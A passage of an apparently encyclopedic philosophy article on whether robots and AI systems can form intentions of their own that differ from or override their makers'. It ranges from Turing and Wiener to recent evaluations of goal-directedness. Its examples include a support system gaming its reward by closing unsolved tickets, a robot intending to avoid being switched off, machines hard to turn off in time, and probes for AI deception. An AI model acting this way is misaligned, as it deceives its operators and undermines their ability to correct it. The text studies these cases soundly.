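Calvin nevertheless thought that the brothers sold Joseph willingly. He distinguished necessity from compulsion, so that a person may do something necessarily without being forced to do it. Later Calvinists usually defend this view with a compatibilist account of freedom, which defines it as the ability to choose according to one's desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their argument that if a person's desires did not determine her decision, she could not make one at all. Their opponents reply that her will determines the decision. They add that most theologians want to say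 that God could have chosen not to create anything, and so already accept that at least one agent can make an undetermined choice.

On Calvin's view, the purpose of Joseph's brothers differed from God's, since they meant harm and he meant good. But they had that purpose only because God ordained it, so they could not prevent the outcome he intended or form an intention he did not intend them to have. They could still break his commandments, so a Calvinist has to distinguish what God commands from what he intends to happen.

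If God ordained the sale and the jealousy behind it, he seems to be the one to blame. Calvin replies that the sun's heat makes a corpse stink, but nobody says the sun's rays stink, because the corruption is in the corpse. This is a reasonable defence of a God who uses people who are already wicked, but it is much weaker if he also ordained their wickedness. Modern philosophers have raised the same difficulty with a story about a goddess who designs a human being to perform an act she has chosen.

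### A creator who takes risks

Climenhaga and Rubio contrast Molina's theory with views on which God's foreknowledge depends on what creatures do. On these views, God foresees Eve's sin because she is going to commit it, so his foreknowledge does not threaten her freedom. But he can't use this knowledge to decide whether to create her or let the serpent near her, so he has to take a risk in making those decisions.

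Critics will object that such a God could not have guaranteed that anyone would survive the famine, since the brothers might have let Joseph go home. A defender can reply that God could have found another way to feed people, just as a competent farmer finds another way to get the work done when a labourer doesn't turn up.

This looks like the view on which a creature can override God's intention in both content and outcome, since God makes Eve so that she will resist the serpent and she gives in. But under the Settling Condition, God cannot have intended that she resist if he leaves the choice to her and knows that he has not settled it. He can only have commanded it and had it as a goal. Nora's parents, by contrast, may sincerely have believed that bringing her up to the work would settle the matter. Because they were wrong about what she would do, they could intend that she run the farm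 and she could override that intention. Those who reject the condition can say that Eve overrode God's intention too, just as Nora's friends would override her intention by staying away on Friday.

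## Whether a manufactured agent's intentions are only its maker's

Suppose Nora's uncle gives up on his gate and builds a robot to protect the hens. When a fox comes near, the robot drives to the henhouse and shuts the door. We would naturally say that the robot intends to keep the fox out. But the uncle may object that the intention is *his*, and that the robot is only his way of carrying it out.

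If he is right, the robot has at most a *derived intention*, one that people credit to a thing only because its maker or user has it. An *underived intention*, which philosophers often call "original", belongs to the agent itself. If all the robot's intentions are the uncle's, it can still break down or surprise him, but it has no intention of its own that could override his.

Much of the debate is about a broader property that philosophers call intentionality, which a state or sign has if it is about something. Beliefs, fears and intentions have it, and so does the word "butter" on a shopping list. The word's intentionality is derived, because it is about butter only because people use it that way, whereas the man carrying the list can think about butter whether or not anybody interprets his thoughts. Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, gives the usual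 reason for comparing a computer to the list, which is that computers handle symbols according to their form, not according to what people intend them to mean. A pocket calculator adds bales of hay and sheep in the same way, and only its user knows which they are. If the robot's inner workings are about foxes only in this derived sense, any intention it has to keep foxes out is derived too.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's child machine

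In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Elsewhere in the notes, she pointed out that it could solve formulas nobody had ever worked out, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. So she thought the engine could tell people something new without originating it.

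Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discusses several versions of Ada Lovelace's remark. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed their teachers planted. Another is that a machine can never surprise us. He says machines often surprise him, largely because he works out what to expect in a hurry and gets it wrong. He expects a critic to attribute the surprise to some creative act on his part, and replies that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

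Turing's more constructive reply is that we could teach a machine instead of writing out everything it should do. An adult's mind depends on its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposes writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The simplest method uses signals for punishment and reward. The engineer builds the machine to be less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

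Rewards and punishments convey very little information, so Turing adds a separate channel for instructions. Suppose the machine has stored the statement that everything its teacher says is true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine infers that it is to do its homework, and it is built to then start. This much is a very good example of Lovelace's view that a machine does only what people order it to do. But Turing adds that the machine may produce other instructions for itself, such as not to use a method when it has found a quicker one.

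Turing argues that a learning machine can change some of its own rules even though its program must already describe how it will react to everything that happens to it. He says the rules that change are less ambitious and only temporarily valid. He compares this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably meaning that Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the constitutional rules for doing so stay the same.

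*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) traces Turing's interest in machines that learn from experience back to 1946. He was right that such a machine's behaviour depends on its history as well as its program. But a tree's rings also depend on its history, and nobody thinks this gives the tree intentions. Dependence on history therefore isn't enough to show that what the machine acquires by learning is an intention.

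### Wiener and Samuel

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, explains how it worked. Samuel could not program it to explore every path through a game, which would have involved about 10⁴⁰ choices and taken 10²¹ centuries. So the program looked only a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. The score was roughly *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* measured a feature of the position and each *w* was that feature's weight. Over many games, some against itself, the program changed the weights and tried other features from a stockpile. It played poorly at first but later beat a human champion.

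In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used programs like this to argue against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted the features. The designer therefore no longer understood many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions, or "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be". He warned that because machines work so fast, people might not find out what one was doing until it was too late to turn it off.

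Wiener compares the problem to one of the contradictions in slavery. A slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Wiener suggests that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Oliver Selfridge had already argued in 1955 that a program might make good decisions even if its programmer did not adequately understand them.

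Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and insists that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that the intentions it seems to show are either the ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Anyone who disagrees, he adds, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

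Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on a 1952 essay in which Wiener himself had denied that the danger of machines came from "an independent will". Samuel still calls Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

The two men disagreed less about intentions than they seemed to, because Wiener's warning does not require the machine to have a will. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it. Everything the plant did followed from the owner's instructions, as Samuel would insist. The owner didn't intend to go bankrupt, and the example doesn't require the plant to have intended it.

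Samuel's claim about subsidiary intentions is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the man with his wife's shopping list decides to go to the dairy first because it shuts at noon. He has this intention only because of her list, and it serves her purpose, but it is still his. She may not know when the dairy shuts. So an intention can follow from another person's and still belong to the person who forms it. To show that the checkers program differs from the husband, Samuel needs his separate claim that a machine has no will, which he asserts with little argument in this passage.

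### Baker's argument that computers cannot act

Lynne Rudder Baker gave an argument for this claim in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981). Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, quotes it as follows, in slightly different words:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
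4. Therefore, machines are not agents.

Berkich points out that Baker wants to show that machines *cannot* be agents, however much engineers improve them, so the third premise has to be that machines *necessarily* lack such a perspective. He also restricts the conclusion to original agency, since a machine might still have agency derived from its designer.

Baker regards the first premise as virtually self-evident. The second depends on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention. On this account, someone who intends to do something is disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it", and no name or description can replace the word "I" in this thought. In the Greek legend, Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius, without realising that he is the killer. His thoughts about the killer are about himself, but they are not first-person thoughts. Baker argues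 that a being incapable of first-person thoughts might be conscious of what it was thinking but not that the thoughts were its own.

For the third premise, she argues that a programmed first-person perspective would have to result from processing information according to rules. She denies that one can arise this way, because no amount of third-person information about oneself compels a shift to first-person knowledge. Oedipus could learn the killer's height, the road he took and the weapon he used without having to conclude "I did it". Likewise, the uncle's robot could hold a complete technical description of robot number 12 without representing that *it* was robot number 12.

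Baker concludes that a computer cannot lie, make a promise, try to avoid a mistake or be malevolent, since each of these requires an intention. If the argument works, a computer could never override its creator's intention with one of its own, though it could still frustrate that intention.

However, Oedipus is a human being. If third-person information never compels anyone to think "I", then people have a first-person perspective without inferring it from such information. So the example does not show that a machine could not have one, unless a machine could get one only by inferring it from information its programmer supplies.

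### Berkich's reply

Berkich argues that Baker sets too strict a standard for what counts as an intention and has too narrow an idea of programming. He does not claim that anyone can program consciousness, and he thinks it would be rash for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be her robot.

Berkich replaces Castañeda's account of intention with Donald Davidson's. On Davidson's account, Smith boards a plane with the intention of flying to London if he has a favourable attitude towards flying there, believes that boarding the plane will get him there, and boards because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause his action in the right way. Berkich adapts an example in which Smith wants to go to London, England, but boards a plane for London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts the plane to England without Smith noticing, so Smith ends up where he wanted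 to go, but only by accident.

Davidson's account does not mention the thought "I shall", but it does require Smith to believe that by boarding he will get to London. Baker could say that this belief, being about himself, already requires self-consciousness. Berkich answers that a thing can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself as "I". Such a belief requires self-representation, which a robot could have if it kept a map with its own position marked on it.

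He adds that Castañeda's account would be too demanding even for people. A caveman chased by a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. This is not quite fair to Castañeda, because he was describing a disposition to have the thought, and a disposition takes no time. Baker's own later work supports Berkich better. She came to distinguish a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one. A dog that wants its bone and knows where it buried it will dig there, from its own point of view, without any concept of itself. If the dog can act on an intention, the second premise of the 1981 argument is too strong.

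Berkich uses a wind-up toy car to explain what is wrong with Baker's picture of programming. The car came with plastic disks, and the pattern of notches around a disk's edge determined the route. If every machine were like this, it could have only the information its programmer had carved into it. But a car with an echo-locator could cut new notches in its own disk when it met an obstacle, and a learning car could adjust the notches according to whether it was getting closer to its goal. Engineers can also develop programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the successful ones, and some programs write other programs.

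Berkich's real-world example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control told them where to go, and the rovers built maps and compared possible routes to get there. He calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort".

Berkich admits that showing a computer can have the attitudes and beliefs Davidson's account requires takes further argument. This is a large gap, because someone who thinks the rovers' intentions are derived will say the same about their beliefs. Davidson's account is also awkward for Berkich to rely on, since Davidson denied that even animals have beliefs. And most of what Berkich says about programming concerns where a machine gets its *information*. The rovers learned about the rocks for themselves, but mission control wanted them to get to the other side.

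### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske tried to fill the first of these gaps by explaining how a state inside a system could mean something for the system itself. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he starts from the fact that some things indicate others, as smoke indicates fire. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature because it bends as the room cools. When it bends far enough, it switches on the furnace. But an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because they knew what its bending indicated, so the meaning of the bending explains what the engineer did.

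Dretske thinks learning can take the engineer's place. Suppose the uncle's robot has a sensor that responds to the scraping sound a fox makes when it digs under the wire, but the uncle has not connected it to any particular movement. The robot tries different movements when it picks up the sound, and gets a reward signal each morning if all the hens are there. After some weeks, the sound reliably makes it shut the door. The robot learned this because the sensor's response indicates a fox. If the response had indicated only wind, shutting the door would have saved no hens and the robot would not have learned to do it.

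On Dretske's account, a state means something for the system itself when the state acquired its causal role through learning, because of what it indicates. The uncle need not know that foxes make this sound, so the connection must be explained by what has happened to the robot rather than by his knowledge.

Dretske holds that an individual acts for a reason only if it learned the response itself. Some moths evade bats when they hear them because natural selection has wired in the response. The response helped the moth's ancestors survive because the sound indicated a bat, but the moth itself inherited the response and did not learn it. Dretske therefore denies that the moth acts for a reason. A robot that leaves the workshop with all its responses fixed would be in the same position.

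Even the robot that learns faces the objection that the uncle decided what would count as a reward. Dretske's account of learning makes a good case that the robot can have something like its own belief about foxes. But an intention also needs an end, and the robot pursues the hens' safety because of how the uncle set up the reward.

Popa makes a similar point about present systems in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa considers software that monitors a person's mental health and learns to recognise warning signs that nobody programmed into it. When the signs are ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm. This makes sense if the overall goal is to get people to seek help, but the designers set that goal. Popa allows that such a system has minimal agency and may set its own goals, but holds that these are only sub-goals that serve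 the ones its designers gave it. An animal's goals, by contrast, come from nature and nurture.

Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility, and it is sensible to look to the designers when the software fails. But the husband who goes to the dairy first is also carrying out part of somebody else's errand, and the intention to go there is his. Where a goal came from does not by itself determine who has the intentions that serve it. It is a separate question whether a machine could also change the final goals its designers gave it.

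### Dennett's survival robot

Daniel Dennett denies that people have a special, underived kind of intentionality that machines lack. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he first imagines a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin that it can't distinguish from a quarter. The state that used to register a quarter now registers the Panamanian coin, and if someone puts in a quarter, the machine has arguably made a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state means depends on what people use it for.

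Most philosophers would accept this about a drinks machine. Dennett then asks his readers to suppose that they want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule for about four hundred years. Somebody or something has to look after the capsule, and the sleeper cannot rely on his descendants. He could build it at a fixed site with a good supply of energy, but the site might become dangerous. So he puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move around, find energy and avoid threats.

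The sleeper can't foresee what the robot will meet, so the robot has to work out its own subsidiary goals. Other people may have built robots for the same reason, and his robot may have to compete or form alliances with those robots. It may begin projects that last a century, and some may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

Dennett argues that those who believe in underived intentionality will have to say the robot's is only derived, since the robot exists to carry out its owner's purpose. But he thinks we are in the same position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot look for food or run away from danger, and natural selection has produced bodies and brains that do these things for them. So if the robot's intentions derive from its owner,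 ours derive from natural selection. Dennett thinks the robot's intentions could be as real as ours, and does not conclude that people have no real intentions.

One direct reply draws on John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which distinguishes the intentionality that people really have from "as-if" intentionality, such as that of water "trying" to reach the bottom of a hill. Natural selection has only the as-if kind, since neither it nor the genes want the genes to survive. The robot's owner, however, really does want to wake up in the twenty-fifth century, so the robot, unlike us, has somebody's intentions to inherit.

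Searle is right that natural selection intends nothing, so our intentions cannot derive from it the way a shopping list's meaning derives from the shopper. But this helps Dennett in another way, because if a process without intentions produced beings who have them, it is hard to see why a robot should lack intentions of its own just because somebody made it on purpose. If two robots were physically identical, but an engineer built one and a mindless process of copying and selection produced the other, it would be very odd for only the second to have intentions of its own.

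Searle can avoid this result because he does not object to machines for having makers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching the characters. The man's answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding, even if the program controls a robot with a camera and moving parts. He would say this of both robots, if running a program is all they do. His critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. But Searle accepts that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, so he does not think a machine's intentions must be its maker's just because somebody made it.

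### What the maker caused and what the maker foresaw

A maker can cause something without intending it, so it is a mistake to infer "it is the maker's intention" from "the maker caused it", as those on Samuel's side often do. A programmer's typing error may cause a machine to stop every Tuesday, though the programmer doesn't intend it to. Nora's parents paid for the biology lessons that made her want to be a physician, but they never intended her to want that. The fact that the maker uses the machine doesn't justify the inference either. Moor points out that Americans use a president to make certain decisions, which is compatible with the president being the one who makes them.

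In the case of the typing error, nobody intends the machine to stop on Tuesdays. The inference may seem more plausible if we overlook this possibility and assume that the intention must be either the maker's or the machine's.

A maker's failure to foresee what a machine does doesn't show that the machine has its own intention either, though people on the other side argue that it does. Turing describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict the next one, but even a reply that nobody can predict is only a number. Turing also said that machines surprised him. If this was because he calculated carelessly, more careful calculation would have prevented the surprise without changing the machines, so his surprise cannot determine whether they had intentions of their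 own.

A maker can also foresee an intention that is not his. Nora's mother knew that the neighbour would lend his baler, but the decision to lend it was still the neighbour's.

Suppose the uncle's robot starts to block the path whenever Nora's father comes to collect the eggs. He sometimes leaves the henhouse door open, and the robot has learned that fewer hens survive on days when he gets in. The uncle caused this behaviour by setting up the reward, but he did not foresee it. Neither fact shows whether the robot intends to keep Nora's father out. The evidence would be better if the robot went round to cut him off when he tried another path, or dropped a patrol that would have left the path open, because on Bratman's account intentions guide planning in these ways. Researchers have proposed formal tests for such cases. If the robot does intend to keep him out, and the uncle still intends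 the family to have their eggs, the robot is overriding the uncle's intention to achieve the goal he gave it.

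## How to test whether an agent's intention differs from its maker's

Nora's uncle could learn more about why his robot blocks her father by moving the hens to a neighbour's barn and letting the robot register that they are safe. If it then lets her father past, it was probably keeping him out to protect the hens, which is what the uncle built it to do. If it still blocks him, there must be some other explanation. Researchers who test for intention also bring about the thing an agent might be aiming at and check whether it still acts.

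### Four explanations of unwanted behaviour

Suppose a company installs a support system to solve its customers' problems, and the system starts closing tickets for problems it hasn't solved. The system may have broken down, or the company may have instructed it badly, for instance by rewarding it for closed tickets. It may also have learned a different goal from the one the company rewarded, or formed an intention of its own.

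A breakdown often produces inconsistent results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure inconsistency by giving an AI model the same task, usually at least 30 times, and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the support system makes a different mistake each time it gets the same ticket, its error is mostly variance, which counts against its pursuing a rival goal. If it closes the ticket unsolved every time, its error is mostly bias. This doesn't rule out a breakdown, because faults can also be regular, such as a typing error that stops a machine every Tuesday.

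Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the gap between what the developers wanted and what they rewarded, and the gap between what they rewarded and what the model does. So the company should compare the system's score with customer complaints. If the score is high but customers complain, the company rewarded the wrong thing. If the score is low, the system may have learned a different goal. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may show only a lack of ability.

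A system can have its own intention even if it was given bad instructions or learned the wrong goal, since people also form intentions because someone misled them. To support the claim that it has one, we would need evidence that the system closes tickets *in order to* achieve something, and that this aim guides its planning in the ways Bratman describes.

### A definition of acting for an outcome

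*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines when an agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome. The agent intended the outcome if something else it could have done would have been just as good for it, had that alternative also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

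The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It intends all of these, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed. Its maker may never have thought about the off switch, but the robot intends to stay on only as a means to what its maker asked for.

Ward and colleagues make this precise with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a circle for something that the decision or chance may affect, and a diamond for the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Arrows run from causes to effects. In Bob's diagram, arrows run from his decision to the insurance and from the insurance to his utility. An arrow also runs from his decision to Alice's car, but none leaves the car. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend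 an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

The full definition compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. An agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as π would have made it

and if *Y* contains nothing unnecessary. This last condition keeps out side effects. A similar condition restricts the circumstances in which *Y* is fixed. Suppose a video service recommends programmes to keep people watching, and one viewer falls asleep with the app running. The service gets its credit whatever it recommends, so it did not intend to keep *her* watching.

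### The support ticket

A customer cannot log in. The system can send her a password reset link and then close the ticket, or it can leave the ticket alone. The link works, so replying both solves her problem and closes the ticket.

Suppose the system's utility is 10 for a closed ticket and 0 for a solved problem, and the computing time needed to reply reduces its utility by 2. Replying is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and leaving the ticket alone is worth 0, so the system replies. The test is then whether leaving the ticket alone would be worth at least 8 if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

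| Outcome guaranteed | Utility of leaving the ticket alone | At least 8? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Ticket closed | 10 | Yes |
| Problem solved | 0 | No |
| Both | 10 | Yes, but "ticket closed" is enough by itself |

The system intended to close the ticket, not to solve the problem. The company would not notice anything wrong, because it got what it wanted.

If the company's reward had given the system a utility of 5 for each outcome, replying would still be worth 8. If only one outcome were guaranteed, leaving the ticket alone would be worth 5, which is less than replying. If both were guaranteed, it would be worth 10, which is more. The system would therefore have intended both outcomes, just as someone may give to charity for two reasons when neither would have been enough by itself.

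Now suppose that the original utilities apply but only customers can close tickets, and do so once their problems are solved. If the customer's problem were guaranteed to be solved, she would close the ticket and the system would get its 10 without replying. So the system now intends to solve her problem, but only as a means to getting the ticket closed. If the company later lets the system close tickets itself, and a stock reply that solves nothing costs 1, the system will stop solving problems, because the stock reply is worth 9 and the working link is worth 8.

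These calculations assume that the system values whatever the company rewards. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers Duff's legal definition, on which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A system that is rewarded for an outcome might plausibly count as wanting it. The system less clearly has the belief if it has learned only which actions are rewarded and has no model of their consequences. It may also have learned to value something that merely accompanied the reward in training.

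### Game-playing agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of their definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. The researcher fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behavior. For example, the company's staff could close some tickets in advance without solving the problems, and solve other customers' problems while leaving their tickets open. If the system ignores the closed tickets and still works on the open ones, it is probably acting to get tickets closed. The two versions agree if the agent does what is best for itself under every such change and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so.

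They apply this version to agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of one of these agents, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed its route to collect the coin. The first agent still ran and jumped competently, and its developers had rewarded the right thing, but it had learned a different goal.

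Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word but continued if the user said "apple".

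The test was harder to interpret when a user asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until he named the explosive, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

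These 2024 results come from only a handful of conversations with a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Hägele and colleagues also later found that models often answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time it was asked about being disconnected. A tester would have to repeat both conversations many times to distinguish an effect of the ambulance from chance.

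### The best explanation

The other test, which comes from Dennett, is to credit a system with intentions, alternatives and control if the best explanation of what it does requires them. List builds his account of free will on this test.

If the support system just sends a link and closes the ticket whenever a message contains the word "password", that rule explains everything it does, and there is no need to mention intentions. But if it writes to one customer, telephones another, and asks a third to open a new ticket so that it can close the old one, the aim of closing tickets explains behaviour that would otherwise look like coincidence. The system also has control, in List's sense, if it would not have acted as it did without this aim, and if with this aim it would do the same in similar circumstances.

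List's test is stricter than Ward and colleagues' in one respect. A thermostat leaves the furnace off if someone has already warmed the room with a log fire, so by the behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' test, it intends the room to be warm. They accept that this version may apply to any system that adapts, and say that it suits systems better the more they resemble rational agents. List excludes both the thermostat and a simple chess computer, because a mechanical explanation of each works just as well and is simpler.

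This seems to make a system's intentions depend on how clever its observers are, since a better engineer might find a mechanical explanation that nobody else could. List can answer that a good explanation in terms of intentions is *evidence* of a real capacity and need not be the capacity itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela has applied this test to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and to an imaginary military drone. He concludes that both have "functional free will", because we can understand and predict them only as agents with goals and choices. He does not claim that they are conscious. His argument holds only if no other explanation of their behavior works, which is easier to maintain about the drone because it doesn't exist and can't be examined.

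### Whose goal it is

Both tests measure how goal-directed a system is. A critic can object that they don't show whose goal the system is pursuing, since an agent that obeys its maker may plan as well as one that rebels.

More elaborate measurements can still fail to show whether a system's goals differ from its developers'. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores. They have not yet validated the test. They use "volition" to mean action that the system starts without a prompt, so a system that drafts contracts could get full marks for volition while pursuing exactly what its developers wanted.

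The same definition can also identify the maker's intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. We learn about the company's reasons by asking why it built the support system as it did, and we may learn about the system's reasons by asking why the system replied to the customer.

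List discusses a related objection from Sven Nyholm, who holds that machines don't act on their own, but only in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage. List replies that a system can still make choices once someone has started it, and may be like a hibernating animal the rest of the time. A military drone that watches a coastline for months could respond to threats that nobody had defined in advance. This is a good reply to the claim that the drone isn't acting, but the drone is still carrying out a task that somebody gave it.

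It is more useful to compare what the maker intended with what the system aims at. The company intended to solve problems, but by Ward and colleagues' test, the system intended only to close tickets. So the system was not simply carrying out the company's intention, wherever its goal came from.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, would question even this comparison. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal may be that cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry, and each answer raises further questions. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness tells us only how well a model fits the system. This goes too far. We may never find the one correct description of the support system's goal, but "solving problems" is a bad description if the system abandons customers as soon as someone else closes their tickets.

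### Evidence from trained systems

Arghal and colleagues tested a language-model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door was in the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts after they removed the door and made the key useless, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those attempts were towards the key. Nobody had asked it to collect keys, so it may have acquired that goal in training, but a habit formed from examples in which keys open doors would explain the detours equally well.

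Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier given only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. The two results are compatible because Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activity while it worked. Even so, representing the goal's location does not establish that the model intends to reach it.

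Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. This suggests that many failures on long tasks are more like accidents than the pursuit of a rival goal.

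The finding doesn't extend to every kind of failure. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the developers' rewards had few flaws. They worry that where the reward is wrong, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. A more capable support system would then close unsolved tickets more reliably. Results from 2025 models also can't establish how newer agents fail.

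Some studies report unsanctioned behaviour, but it can be hard to tell whether it went against anyone's intention. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a user tells a model to send an email opposing an important purchase of computer hardware, and the researchers see whether it refuses. In another, the model's parent company seems to be spying on a competitor, and the model can report this to someone who claims to be from the Department of Justice. When the researchers left out the four most ambiguous scenarios, two of their main results hardly changed, but in two others, strategic considerations explained much less of the models' behaviour.

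Evidence from inside a model can be ambiguous too. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned AI needs stronger evidence, examines probes meant to detect a model's intention to deceive. The researchers had models say false things without deceiving anyone, for instance by being sarcastic or playing a fourteenth-century farmer. A probe that also reacts to these statements may be detecting falsehood rather than an intention to deceive.

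Even perfect evidence of this kind would not show that a system's intention is underived, meaning that it belongs to the system itself. If nobody at the company intended to leave customers without help, the system cannot have inherited that intention from anyone, but it might have no intention at all. Someone who agrees with Searle that following a program is never enough for a mind would accept every measurement and still say that the system only behaves *as if* it intended to close tickets. Dennett would reply that if intentions best explain what the system does, there is nothing further to find out.

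## Whether an agent designed to act as planned acts on its own intentions

One can doubt that a support system intends anything, but it is hard to doubt that a healthy adult does. An *original design case* is a thought experiment in which a designer makes an agent so that it will later perform a chosen act. In the best-known case, the agent is a human being who deliberates, forms an intention and acts on it, exactly as his designer planned. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether he is responsible for what he does. That is a separate question from whether the intention is his own, and the answers may differ.

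### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele described the case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), and Fischer quotes the passage at length in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its laws, so she can work out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular constitution, placed in a woman, Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She puts the zygote's atoms together accordingly. Thirty years later, the man, Ernie, deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it. He is mentally healthy, well informed and very self-controlled, and nobody has forced any of the relevant attitudes on him.

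Mele leaves the act and the event unnamed. Suppose Ernie owns a painting he once promised to his sister. He needs money for a workshop, thinks about the promise for several days, and sells the painting to a foreign collector. Diana wanted the painting to leave the country.

Mele's argument, which philosophers call the zygote argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
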